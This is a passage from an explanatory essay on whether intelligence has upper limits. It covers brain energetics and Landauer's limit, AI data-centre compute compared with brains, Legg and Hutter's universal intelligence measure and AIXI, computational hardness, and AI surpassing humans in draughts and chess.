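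Cannell argues that our brains are already too large for the amount we can learn in a lifetime. He bases this on the Chinchilla scaling rule for artificial neural networks, a rule for dividing a fixed computing budget between a larger network and more training data. Under this rule, a network should train on about 20 fragments of text for every adjustable connection. A human brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> connections, so it should learn from about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> pieces of data.

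Critics replied that nobody knows how to convert a human life into such units. By the age of 30, a person has lived about a billion seconds and might have heard and read a billion words, about two million times fewer than the rule requires. But the eyes send the brain roughly ten million bits a second, or 10<sup>16</sup> bits over those 30 years, which is five times what the rule requires. The rule also describes how to reach a given performance with the least computation. A network that is too large by this standard still learns more from the same data than a smaller one. And a machine can learn from far more than one lifetime of experience.

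Cannell's next reason is that whales and elephants, whose bodies could carry much larger brains than ours, levelled off at roughly our number of neurons and connections. He suggests they should have evolved more neurons if more were very useful. But by the counts in the table, they have far fewer neurons in the cortex than we do. Their neurons are also larger and more widely spaced, so a bigger brain is less worthwhile for them than for a primate. And evolution adds neurons only if they help an animal leave more descendants. Without hands, a whale might gain very little from mathematical ability, so whales are weak evidence about how much more mathematics a larger brain could do.

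Cannell's last reason is that none of the roughly 100 billion people who have lived shows any sign of having been ten times as able as von Neumann or Einstein. But even the best of 100 billion people should be only slightly more able than the best of von Neumann's generation. Everyone who has lived also had a brain of the present human design, so their record is little evidence about larger brains.

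Cannell has a better argument about what happened between apes and humans. He thinks our ancestors' brains tripled in size and spent about twice as long learning, without much improvement in their basic design. In his account, these changes had huge effects because they made language possible, and language allowed knowledge to accumulate. He doesn't think another threshold of that kind remains. If he is right, a second tripling would bring much less than the first. Nobody has ruled out another threshold, but the argument from size depends on there being one, or at least on a steady gain from each increase, and the chimpanzee comparison alone is evidence of neither.

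Even Cannell doesn't think this makes powerful AI impossible. He wrote in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that the main obstacle is knowing the right algorithms, and that if we understood what is still unknown about the brain, about 1,000 graphics chips could run about 1,000 agents that share one brain-sized network.

### How much of human success is culture

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), goes further than Cannell. It argues that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none". Humans have a strong instinct to imitate, so each generation can copy useful discoveries and occasionally add to them. Larger brains and longer childhoods then evolved because there was more to learn, and difficult births were a side effect.

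The essay's examples show how little people can work out alone. European explorers starved in the Arctic, where the Inuit knew how to hunt, dress and build shelters. The Romans never invented a convenient way to write numbers, though any child can now learn one. Einstein built on the work of Maxwell and Riemann. Von Neumann's second theorem, which Gödel had already found, also supports this, since two people can hardly reach the same result within weeks unless both are building on earlier work.

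This is a good reason not to treat achievement as a direct measure of intelligence. If we credit all of modern science to a tripling of the brain, we greatly overestimate what the tripling did for any one person. The essay also argues that more knowledge becomes far more valuable than a higher IQ, and illustrates this with a choice between an IQ of 200 and early access to the next fifty years of research papers.

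The claim that individual intelligence hardly differs is much harder to believe. Chimpanzees that grew up in human homes, surrounded by human culture, did not learn to talk. An instinct to imitate might explain part of this, but copying a proof or a grammar also requires understanding it. Culture also can't explain why children in the same summer course learned at very different speeds, and someone has to make the discoveries that others copy.

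Culture is also unlikely to set an upper limit on machine intelligence. Machines can read far more of what people have written than any person could, and one copy can pass on what it has learned to all the others. The essay accepts that machines could be more intelligent than people. It mainly objects to the idea that a machine could work out how to do something unprecedented without experiments and failures. This objection is about how fast a more intelligent mind could gain knowledge, so it is compatible with a very large difference in ability between machines and people.

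### Why evolution has not made us cleverer

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a test for any plan to improve the human body or mind. If the change would be an improvement, why hasn't evolution already made it? They described three kinds of good answer: conditions may have changed so that an old drawback no longer matters, evolution may have favoured something other than what we value, or evolution may have been unable to make the change.

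The limits that evolution faced on brain size matter less now that food is plentiful and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads. Greater mathematical talent probably did little to help people raise children in the Stone Age, so natural selection would not have strongly favoured it. Evolution also had no way to replace axons with optical fibres. All three reasons apply even more strongly to machines, so evolution's failure to produce better minds is weak evidence that engineers will fail too. There is more reason to doubt a change to an existing brain that evolution could easily have tried, such as raising the level of one of its chemicals.

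In *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig concentrated on changes of that sort. They pointed out that drugs for attention or memory often help at moderate doses but do harm at higher ones, and that improving one ability can make another worse. They attributed this to trade-offs. For example, someone who concentrates completely on one task may miss something important elsewhere, but can't finish the task if they notice everything.

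Trade-offs like these also arise without neurons. A chess program with a fixed amount of time has to choose between examining a few moves deeply and many moves briefly, and no setting is best for every position. On a faster computer, the program can both examine more moves and look further ahead, but it still has to divide its time between the two.

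## Physical limits on brains and computers

A faster computer can ease a trade-off like the chess program's, but physics limits the speed and size of any computer, whether it is made of neurons, silicon or whatever might replace them. Physical laws set a minimum energy for some steps of a computation and a maximum speed for signals, and they make heat harder to remove as a machine grows.

### The energy cost of erasing a bit

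In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer's logical operations have to give off heat only when they lose information. Von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat, which was not quite right, according to Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000).

Suppose a computer resets a bit to 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states of the bit become one. But the laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the difference has to survive somewhere else. It ends up in the random motion of molecules in the surroundings, which is heat. The least heat per erased bit is

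$$E_{\min} = kT \ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Carlsmith uses this calculation in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study he wrote for the grant-making organisation in 2020.

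Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information, so it does not cap computation itself. Swapping 0 and 1 loses nothing, because the original can be worked out from the result. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could do any calculation using only reversible steps like this one. It would save its intermediate results and later run backwards to clear them. The extra time and memory seem manageable, but the hardware would have to waste almost no energy, and nobody knows how to build it on a useful scale. Cooling would also help, since the limit is proportional to temperature. In deep space, at about 3 kelvin, a computer could erase about a hundred times as many bits per joule as a brain could.

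### How much a brain computes

Engineers usually rate computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An operation is a piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Carlsmith found it plausible that between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain does. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> at under 10%.

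Comparing these figures with the 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures doesn't give the brain's efficiency, because the units differ. Carlsmith imagines someone who plans to build a brick bridge and knows that each brick takes a pound of mortar and that the old bridge nearby used at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is made of bricks, 100,000 bricks will be enough for the new one, but if it is steel, the amount of mortar doesn't show how many bricks the new one needs. The brain may be like the steel bridge, since it doesn't have to do anything that resembles arithmetic on a chip.

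The number of operations assumed can determine how close the brain appears to be to the Landauer minimum. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) concludes that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum, assuming 6.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second with 128 bits erased in each. With Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the same method would put the brain nearly 8,000 times above the minimum. Sandberg (2016) warned in *Energetics of the brain and AI* that starting from an assumed number of operations "will give you any answer you want".

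*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that one nerve pulse uses about 23 trillionths of a joule, enough to erase 7.8 billion bits. The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave Carlsmith a rough estimate that a pulse carries 10 bits. Comparing these figures may understate what a pulse does, because it can reach thousands of synapses (the junctions between neurons), each of which processes it. But even if 10,000 synapses each performed a useful operation, the pulse would use enough energy to erase 780,000 bits per operation.

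The physicist David Wolpert also expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). But he thinks some biological processes, such as building proteins in cells, are very efficient.

### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that the brain uses about a million times the minimum energy physically possible, while Cannell estimated about ten times. If Yudkowsky is right, hardware could still become far more efficient after it matches the brain, but on Cannell's estimate, engineers will have made most of the possible efficiency gains by the time they match it.

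Cannell reached his estimate by adding three energy requirements to Landauer's minimum, which is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV) at room temperature. In *Brain Efficiency*, he argues that a reliable switch needs up to 1 eV, because heat will often flip a bit that uses less. He treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies two numbers, and calculates that it needs about 100,000 charged particles, or some 6,000 eV, to be as precise as 8-bit arithmetic. He also assumes that a signal must use about one bit's worth of energy per nanometre of wire.

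DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that the laws of thermodynamics don't require any of these energy losses. A computer can recover most of the energy that held a bit in place. A digital device could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV. A multiplier of ordinary design erases about 500 bits per multiplication, according to an estimate that Carlsmith cites, but even that would need only about 10 eV at Landauer's limit. Data can also travel any distance without using energy, as it does on a hard drive drifting through space.

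Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat and are the only kind people know how to build. The brain is also this kind of computer. He agreed that he should have stated the restriction more often.

His claim about wires is doubtful even for conventional electronics. The physicist Steven Byrnes explains in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that a transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would be readable at the far end of a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both. Because the loss rises with the square of the voltage, they lose roughly (500/0.7)<sup>2</sup>, or 500,000, times as much energy in their wires as necessary. Tiny converters that raise the voltage at the end of each wire or mechanical switches that work at low voltage would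 solve this. Byrnes thinks such devices are possible in principle but doesn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports the results of a contest to check Cannell's analysis. Byrnes and DaemonicSigil were among the four winners. Another winner, spxtr, calculated the losses in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. With one watt of input, the cable loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. The loss per bit per millimetre is less than a hundredth of the minimum Cannell proposed. The cable is almost three centimetres thick, so it can't replace the wires in a chip or a brain, but it shows that Cannell's minimum is not a general law. The organiser, who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more sceptical of them, though he described his judgment as a layman's.

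The critics seem to be right about the physics, but Cannell may still be right that current kinds of machines will have trouble using much less energy than the brain for the same operations. The brain may not need all of those operations, though. Engineers can often remove a large share of the connections in an artificial neural network with little effect on what it does, and the same could be true of the brain.

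### Delay, heat and memory

The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second. Light travels at 300 million metres a second, three million times as fast, and would cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter in about 42 milliseconds. A signal in a slow axon, at 3.5 metres a second, takes about as long to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In an Earth-sized computer linked by optical fibre, a signal between opposite sides would take about 100 milliseconds, because light travels a third slower in glass and the cables would have to go around the planet.

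The planet-sized computer would be very slow compared with its own parts, however, because a chip that takes a billion steps a second would take 42 million steps in the time one message crossed the planet. *Brain Efficiency* points out that the fastest signals travel about 10 centimetres per step in both brains and chips, although a step lasts about a millisecond in a brain and a nanosecond in a chip. So if all the parts of a mind have to exchange information at every step, it can't be both very large and very fast. A mind the size of the galaxy, which Ord mentions as a distant possibility, would need about 100,000 years to send one message from edge to edge, so it would have to work more like a civilisation than a single thinker. These delays matter less for work that divides easily, such as testing a million separate designs.

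Making a machine compact shortens the delays but concentrates the heat. Cannell calculates that a copy of the brain's circuits running a thousand times faster would use a thousand times the power, or 10 kilowatts if the original needed 10 watts. At the size of a brain, it would have to lose nearly 200,000 watts through each square metre of its surface. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, gives off more heat per square metre, but heat is harder to remove from the middle of a solid block than from a thin chip. A copy running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts and give off about three times as much heat per square metre as the surface of the Sun. Its designers would have to spread it out and accept longer delays, or find a way to use less energy.

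Memory is a further problem, because most computers store data away from the circuits that use it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives typical energy figures for current chips. One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), but reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times the energy of an arithmetic operation.

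Cannell estimated that a graphics chip would use about 3,000 joules to read every connection in a brain-sized network once. Doing this a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this energy use by storing the strength of each connection in the synapse that uses it. Chips can reduce it by using each connection strength many times after fetching it, for example for a thousand copies of the same mind thinking about different things. This is why Cannell expected 1,000 chips to run about 1,000 agents. The same hardware would be much less efficient at running one.

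### The ultimate bounds

Even a reversible computer would have a maximum speed. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* can change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2*E*/*πħ* times a second, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2*π*. Lloyd calculated that a hypothetical one-kilogram laptop that could use its whole mass as energy would perform at most 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors would not change the total speed, because each would run proportionally slower. Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in the 1960s, though critics found faults in his derivation.

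Nobody expects to build such a laptop. A kilogram of matter contains as much energy as a 21-megaton nuclear bomb releases, and the machine would have to control all of it exactly. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates that gravity lowers Lloyd's bound by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. It also considers a more realistic machine that stores its data in atomic nuclei and could perform at most about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. This is still 10<sup>25</sup> times Carlsmith's middle figure for the brain, so these laws cannot limit machines to near the human level.

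### Twenty watts and a gigawatt

Efficiency limits what a mind can do with each joule, but its total capability also depends on how many joules it gets. A human brain uses about 20 a second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the computing equipment at the largest site, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, could draw about 1,037 megawatts, enough to power 52 million brains. Even if Cannell were right and no machine could ever use energy more efficiently than a brain, a site like this could perform as much computation as that many people if its hardware matched the brain's efficiency.

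Present chips may be well short of that. The second-largest site, Colossus 2, draws about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that it would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. How many brains this equals depends on the estimate for one brain:

| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Brains that Colossus 2 could match | Brain's computation per joule, relative to Colossus 2 |
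|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 140 million | 0.3 times |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.4 million | 34 times |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 14,000 | 3,400 times |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.4 | 34 million times |

Even by the estimate in the last row, which Carlsmith considered very pessimistic, one existing site has enough raw arithmetic capacity for a human mind. The comparison leaves out memory and communication, but chips do well there too. By Christiano's rough figures, a single V100 chip from 2017 moves data over long distances about 300 times as fast as a brain does. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

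Brains have a clearer advantage in learning. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) write that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use. A 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in its first 30 years, which the New Carlisle data centre could use in 18 seconds. Data centre owners can, however, pay for the extra energy that AI systems need.

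More computation does not necessarily mean more intelligence. A site with the computing power of a million brains might run a million ordinary minds, one mind at a million times the speed, or one much larger mind, and only the last would clearly be a different kind of thinker. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) borrows the writer Vernor Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh expects the physical limits on machines to be much higher than those on brains, but sees no reason why other limits on intelligence must be far above us. Carlsmith's figures also assume the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. Ord adds that even unlimited computing power might not make present AI systems good at everything, because their training works best on tasks where a program can check the answer.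 The ability gained from extra computation depends on the algorithms and the problems, so it cannot be worked out from physical limits alone.

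## Mathematical limits on any reasoner

Mathematicians can ignore physical limits and ask what a reasoner could achieve with unlimited computation. Under one definition of intelligence, even that reasoner could not exceed a fixed maximum.

### A score with a maximum

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, test or job in which the agent acts and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

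An agent's score is its expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate, added up with more weight on simple environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here *π* is the agent, *μ* is an environment from the set *E*, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. *K*(*μ*), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth.

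The weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations, and so do IQ tests. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would call 58 the intelligent answer. The measure also rewards breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score lower than a very simple program that records which actions have led to rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

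Hutter calls the agent with the highest possible score AIXI. It treats every environment that a computer could simulate as a hypothesis, and starts by giving simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lowers the rest. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible plan, takes the first action of the best one, and repeats the process. It explores whenever the knowledge is likely to bring enough reward later, so it needs no separate curiosity drive.

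No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out *K* for every environment. Hutter concluded in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that intelligence on this measure has a maximum that machines can approach but never reach. Chess also has a best strategy that is out of reach in practice, because finding it would take far too much computation.

Ordinary programs can, however, get arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the measure that gives less weight to distant rewards. A program could use a table of AIXI's moves for every possible history up to some length. After that, it could act at random, because the remaining rewards would hardly affect its score. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in.

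The maximum score of 1 is less informative than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter built it into their measure by capping the reward in each environment and using weights that add up to no more than 1. As with Ord's error rates, a change of scale could turn the same maximum into infinity, although Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural for a game like chess. He also suggests that a tiny lead near the maximum might decide which of two competing agents survives.

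Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum, but he can't rule it out. *Universal Intelligence* also leaves open how far below it people are, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses and might do badly in unfamiliar environments.

### Objections to the measure

The length of a program depends on its language, and so on the reference machine chosen to run it. Legg and Hutter argued that this choice hardly matters, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs for one machine into programs for another. They were right about pure prediction, where changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. But a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, which can make an agent that has to act perform very badly.

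Leike and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent's first action brings either full reward or no reward for ever. Some reference machines give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent then scores above 0.999 if it chooses correctly and below 0.001 if it doesn't, whatever else it can do. For any version of AIXI built for a different machine, Leike and Hutter can construct an environment of this kind where its first action is wrong.

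AIXI can also fail because of its starting beliefs. Its reference machine can make it almost certain that departing from a particular routine will end all rewards. AIXI will then follow the routine as long as doing so brings some reward, so it will never find out that the belief is false. If the routine predicts bits correctly only a third of the time, AIXI will do worse than random guessing. With a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing earns almost the maximum score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that a bad choice of machine can prevent AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

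A maximum still exists for each reference machine, but the distance between people and that maximum is undefined until someone chooses the machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats Legg and Hutter's suggestion to use the machine with the fewest internal states. Leike and Hutter considered requiring short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. An attempt to find a natural machine by studying how easily machines simulate one another also failed.

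In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) tries to avoid the problem. He argues that software has no performance apart from the hardware that runs it, and defines a different upper bound, in which the best learner chooses the least specific rule that fits its examples. This bound holds within a fixed vocabulary for describing the world and assumes that all tasks in that vocabulary are equally likely. Those choices seem to play much the same role as the reference machine. Bennett also observes that a higher limit may be of little use, since greater intelligence would probably not improve a person's driving and can't find meaning in random noise.

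AIXI is also a strange model for a real mind because it stands outside the world it reasons about. It considers only environments that a computer could simulate, so it can't recognise itself, or another AIXI, as part of its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a modified version that can reason about agents like itself. That version still has unlimited computation, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

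Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only a definition, not a practical way to compare real systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still regard AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit on machine intelligence, but add that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for steady gains in score. The theory therefore supports the existence of an upper limit but gives little idea of how high it is.

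### Problems that outgrow the computer

Some problems have no general solution method, however much time is available. For example, no program can decide, for every program it might receive, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no intelligent machine could escape such limits. The machine would have to obey the laws of physics, and a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can apparently simulate any process those laws allow.

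Many other problems are solvable in principle but require a very large amount of computation as they grow. The satisfiability problem, for example, is to find values for a set of yes-or-no variables that meet every condition on a list. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. A computer that checks 10<sup>18</sup> combinations a second would need about one second for 60 variables, two weeks for 80 and 40,000 years for 100. Making it a million times faster would add only about 20 variables, because 2<sup>20</sup> is roughly a million. Even Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram laptop could check every combination of only about 168 variables in a second, if each check took one operation.

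These figures are for brute force, and nobody has proved that every method must be so slow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that the hardest cases of satisfiability always take exponentially growing time. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of this conjecture. A refutation would not necessarily make these problems easy, since the time required could still grow very quickly.

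The technologist Ramez Naam used this kind of steep growth in difficulty to argue against a rapid rise in machine intelligence. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, or 70% as intelligent as itself.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern replies to Naam that an AI would never have to settle for a successor 70% as intelligent as itself, because it could copy itself. Gwern also argues more generally that the famous results about hard problems concern exact answers to every possible case, and *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point. People and machines rarely need an exact answer or a method that works in every case.

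The known exact methods for finding the shortest route through a large number of cities can require an enormous amount of computation. Yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. Satisfiability programs also do far better on many practical problems than brute force would suggest. One planning program solved a case with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time it took to translate the problem. Practical cases often have a structure the program can use, which the worst cases lack.

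Someone who can't solve a problem can also change it. A warehouse robot that steers badly can follow lines painted on the floor. This approach can work even in codebreaking, where a nearly correct key is usually no more use than a wrong one. Gwern notes that American intelligence agencies have often avoided breaking the mathematics by stealing keys, tampering with computers or finding mistakes in the software.

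Gwern also rejects the assumption that a slightly better solver gets only slightly better results. A player who wins 60% of individual games will win about 98% of 101-game matches. A delivery company with a profit margin of a few percent could gain a great deal from routes 1% shorter. In such cases the winner only needs to be better than its rivals, however far they all are from perfection.

Hardness is still a useful warning. A commenter in *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a forum discussion with the same title as Gwern's essay, pointed out that complexity theory correctly predicts that sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum mechanics is hard. The investor Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, considers hardness a better basis than intelligence for judging what AI can do. But hardness is a property of the problem, so it limits people as well as machines.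 It can show that a machine will never solve every case exactly, but it gives no reason to expect the machine's approximations to be about as good as ours.

### Forecasts and missing facts

Chaotic systems magnify small errors, so a forecaster with perfect reasoning and unlimited computation can still fail for lack of precise data. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast that starts with an error *ε* stays within a tolerable error Δ for

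$$T = d \log_2\left(\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

days. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Each extra day then requires measurements about 1.4 times as precise, and ten extra days require measurements 32 times as precise. Making them a million times as precise would add only 40 days. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the smallest disturbances in the atmosphere tend to grow fastest.

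Von Neumann, who worked on weather prediction, thought there was a way round this. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson's summary of a lecture from about 1950, von Neumann promised to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. If small disturbances have large effects, a small push at the right moment could change the weather. But whoever applied it would need precise measurements, and Genewein and colleagues list limited precision as a constraint on control as well as prediction.

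Sometimes the evidence doesn't contain the relevant fact. Legg and Hutter imagine a stranger who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player gets the note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player will be saying yes every time, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. More intelligence wouldn't help unless something earlier had hinted at the danger.

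Even when experiments can supply the missing facts, a reasoner needs to run a minimum number of experiments. If a million explanations are equally likely, each yes-or-no experiment can be relied on to eliminate at most half of those remaining, so a perfect reasoner would need about 20 experiments to find the right one. A person who chose experiments badly might need thousands, so greater intelligence could reduce the number a lot, but it could not reliably reduce it below about 20.

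Experiments also take time. A machine could run many at once, but Genewein and colleagues point out that living things, economies and societies develop at their own speed, so experiments on them can't be hurried unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the real experiment. They also warn that general limits like these seldom settle whether a particular achievement, such as a cure for ageing, is possible.

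### Whether people can already understand everything

The physicist David Deutsch has a different reason to doubt that minds could be vastly better than ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that has an explanation. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replied that if we lack only speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we already do with pencil and paper. According to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he thinks an AI would also be a universal explainer, so it would not differ from us in kind.

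In a version of this argument from internet forums, an ordinary person is closer to the best possible mind than to a honeybee. The reasoning is that somewhere between bees and people, brains became able to learn any language or branch of mathematics, and that no similar step remains. A superintelligence would then be like a very clever person with a faster brain, more memory and a longer attention span. Cannell similarly views language as a threshold with no later equivalent.

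Part of the argument's appeal comes from the theory of computation. With enough paper and time, a person can follow the steps of any program, and no computer can do more than that. But the same reasoning would apply to much simpler creatures. Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks, which might in some sense work out human civilisation, though the understanding would be in the notebooks rather than in the ant. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* makes the same objection, saying that as a small child he could have learned to carry out every logical step of a computation without knowing why he was doing it.

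Defenders reply that nobody can teach an ant even to follow a program, while people invented programs. This is a real difference, but people still lack the time and paper to carry out very long programs by hand. A person who carried out one step a second for 50 years, without sleeping, would complete about 1.6 billion steps, which a chip running a billion steps a second would finish in less than two seconds. Computers can take over the calculation, as Deutsch says, but a person has to understand the result, and some explanations might take longer than a lifetime to absorb.

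Differences among people are a good test of the argument. DYEL's *Universal explainers*, a summary of Deutsch's idea, accepts that people differ in speed, memory and inclination but says they share the same underlying capacity. The children who learned a high-school course twice as fast as their classmates fit this description. Suppose someone with an IQ of 70 had endless time and notebooks. If that person would never discover quantum mechanics, then either universality begins somewhere within the human range or it comes in degrees, in which case a better mind could have more of it than we do. If the person would eventually succeed, then speed, memory and inclination are enough to explain the whole practical difference between that person and von Neumann. His colleagues mostly praised his speed and recall, so a machine that exceeded us only in those ways could still be very far ahead.

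### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds into a system that far outperforms any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much better at thinking. Deutsch's argument allows the first two, but little of the third beyond what a larger memory can provide.

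Vinge's dog would not learn to play chess just by thinking faster, and in some cases extra speed has even less effect. Hutter imagines a simulated world in which the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants would notice nothing, while people outside would see them act faster but not more wisely. If only the inhabitants sped up, they could think more about each observation and make better decisions, but there may be a limit to what they could learn from the same information.

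Hutter finds no clear link between the number of people who take part in a decision and its quality. Machines could cooperate more closely than people because they can copy their memories exactly and share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues therefore require a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. A collective could meet that standard even if each member understood only what a person could.

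Animals are the best evidence that minds can differ in quality. Hutter notes that people are more intelligent than dogs but no faster. Deutsch could accept this comparison and still deny that any mind could exceed ours in the same way, though he has no proof of this.

Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. A large, fast society of ordinary minds might therefore invent better minds, so Deutsch could be right about what people can achieve in the end even if some minds are far better than ours now.

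A million times more speed adds about 20 variables to a brute-force search on a satisfiability problem, while better methods have allowed programs to solve some problems with millions of variables. People invented those methods, and other people can learn them. But finding a method is much harder than understanding it once someone has explained it, and a mind that kept finding methods we had missed would be better than ours in quality even if we could follow all its explanations.

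## AI systems that exceed the best humans

Some AI systems have found methods that people had missed, first in board games and more recently in mathematics. When a machine beats the best person at a task, the result proves that the person was not at the limit, which evidence from genetics and physics can only suggest. In a few cases, mathematicians also know exactly where the limit is.

### Draughts, chess and Go

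The first draughts program ran in 1951. In 1994 a program called Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who was far ahead of every other human player. They drew six games before Tinsley withdrew with pancreatic cancer, so Chinook took the title without having beaten him in a match. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which had built Chinook, proved that either side can force a draw from the starting position. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* treats this proof as the end of progress, although a program could still get better at luring weaker players into mistakes.

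Draughts therefore has a task ceiling, and Tinsley was close to it. In an earlier match with Chinook, in 1992, he drew 33 of the 39 games. Unless Tinsley made a serious mistake, even a perfect player could only have drawn with him. Nobody could have told from his lead over other people how little room was left above him. The same could in principle be true of von Neumann's lead.

Chess can be played far better than the best humans play it. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program played at about 800 Elo, a beginner's rating, though this figure comes from an unsourced diagram. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the highest rating any person has ever had (Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014). By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558.

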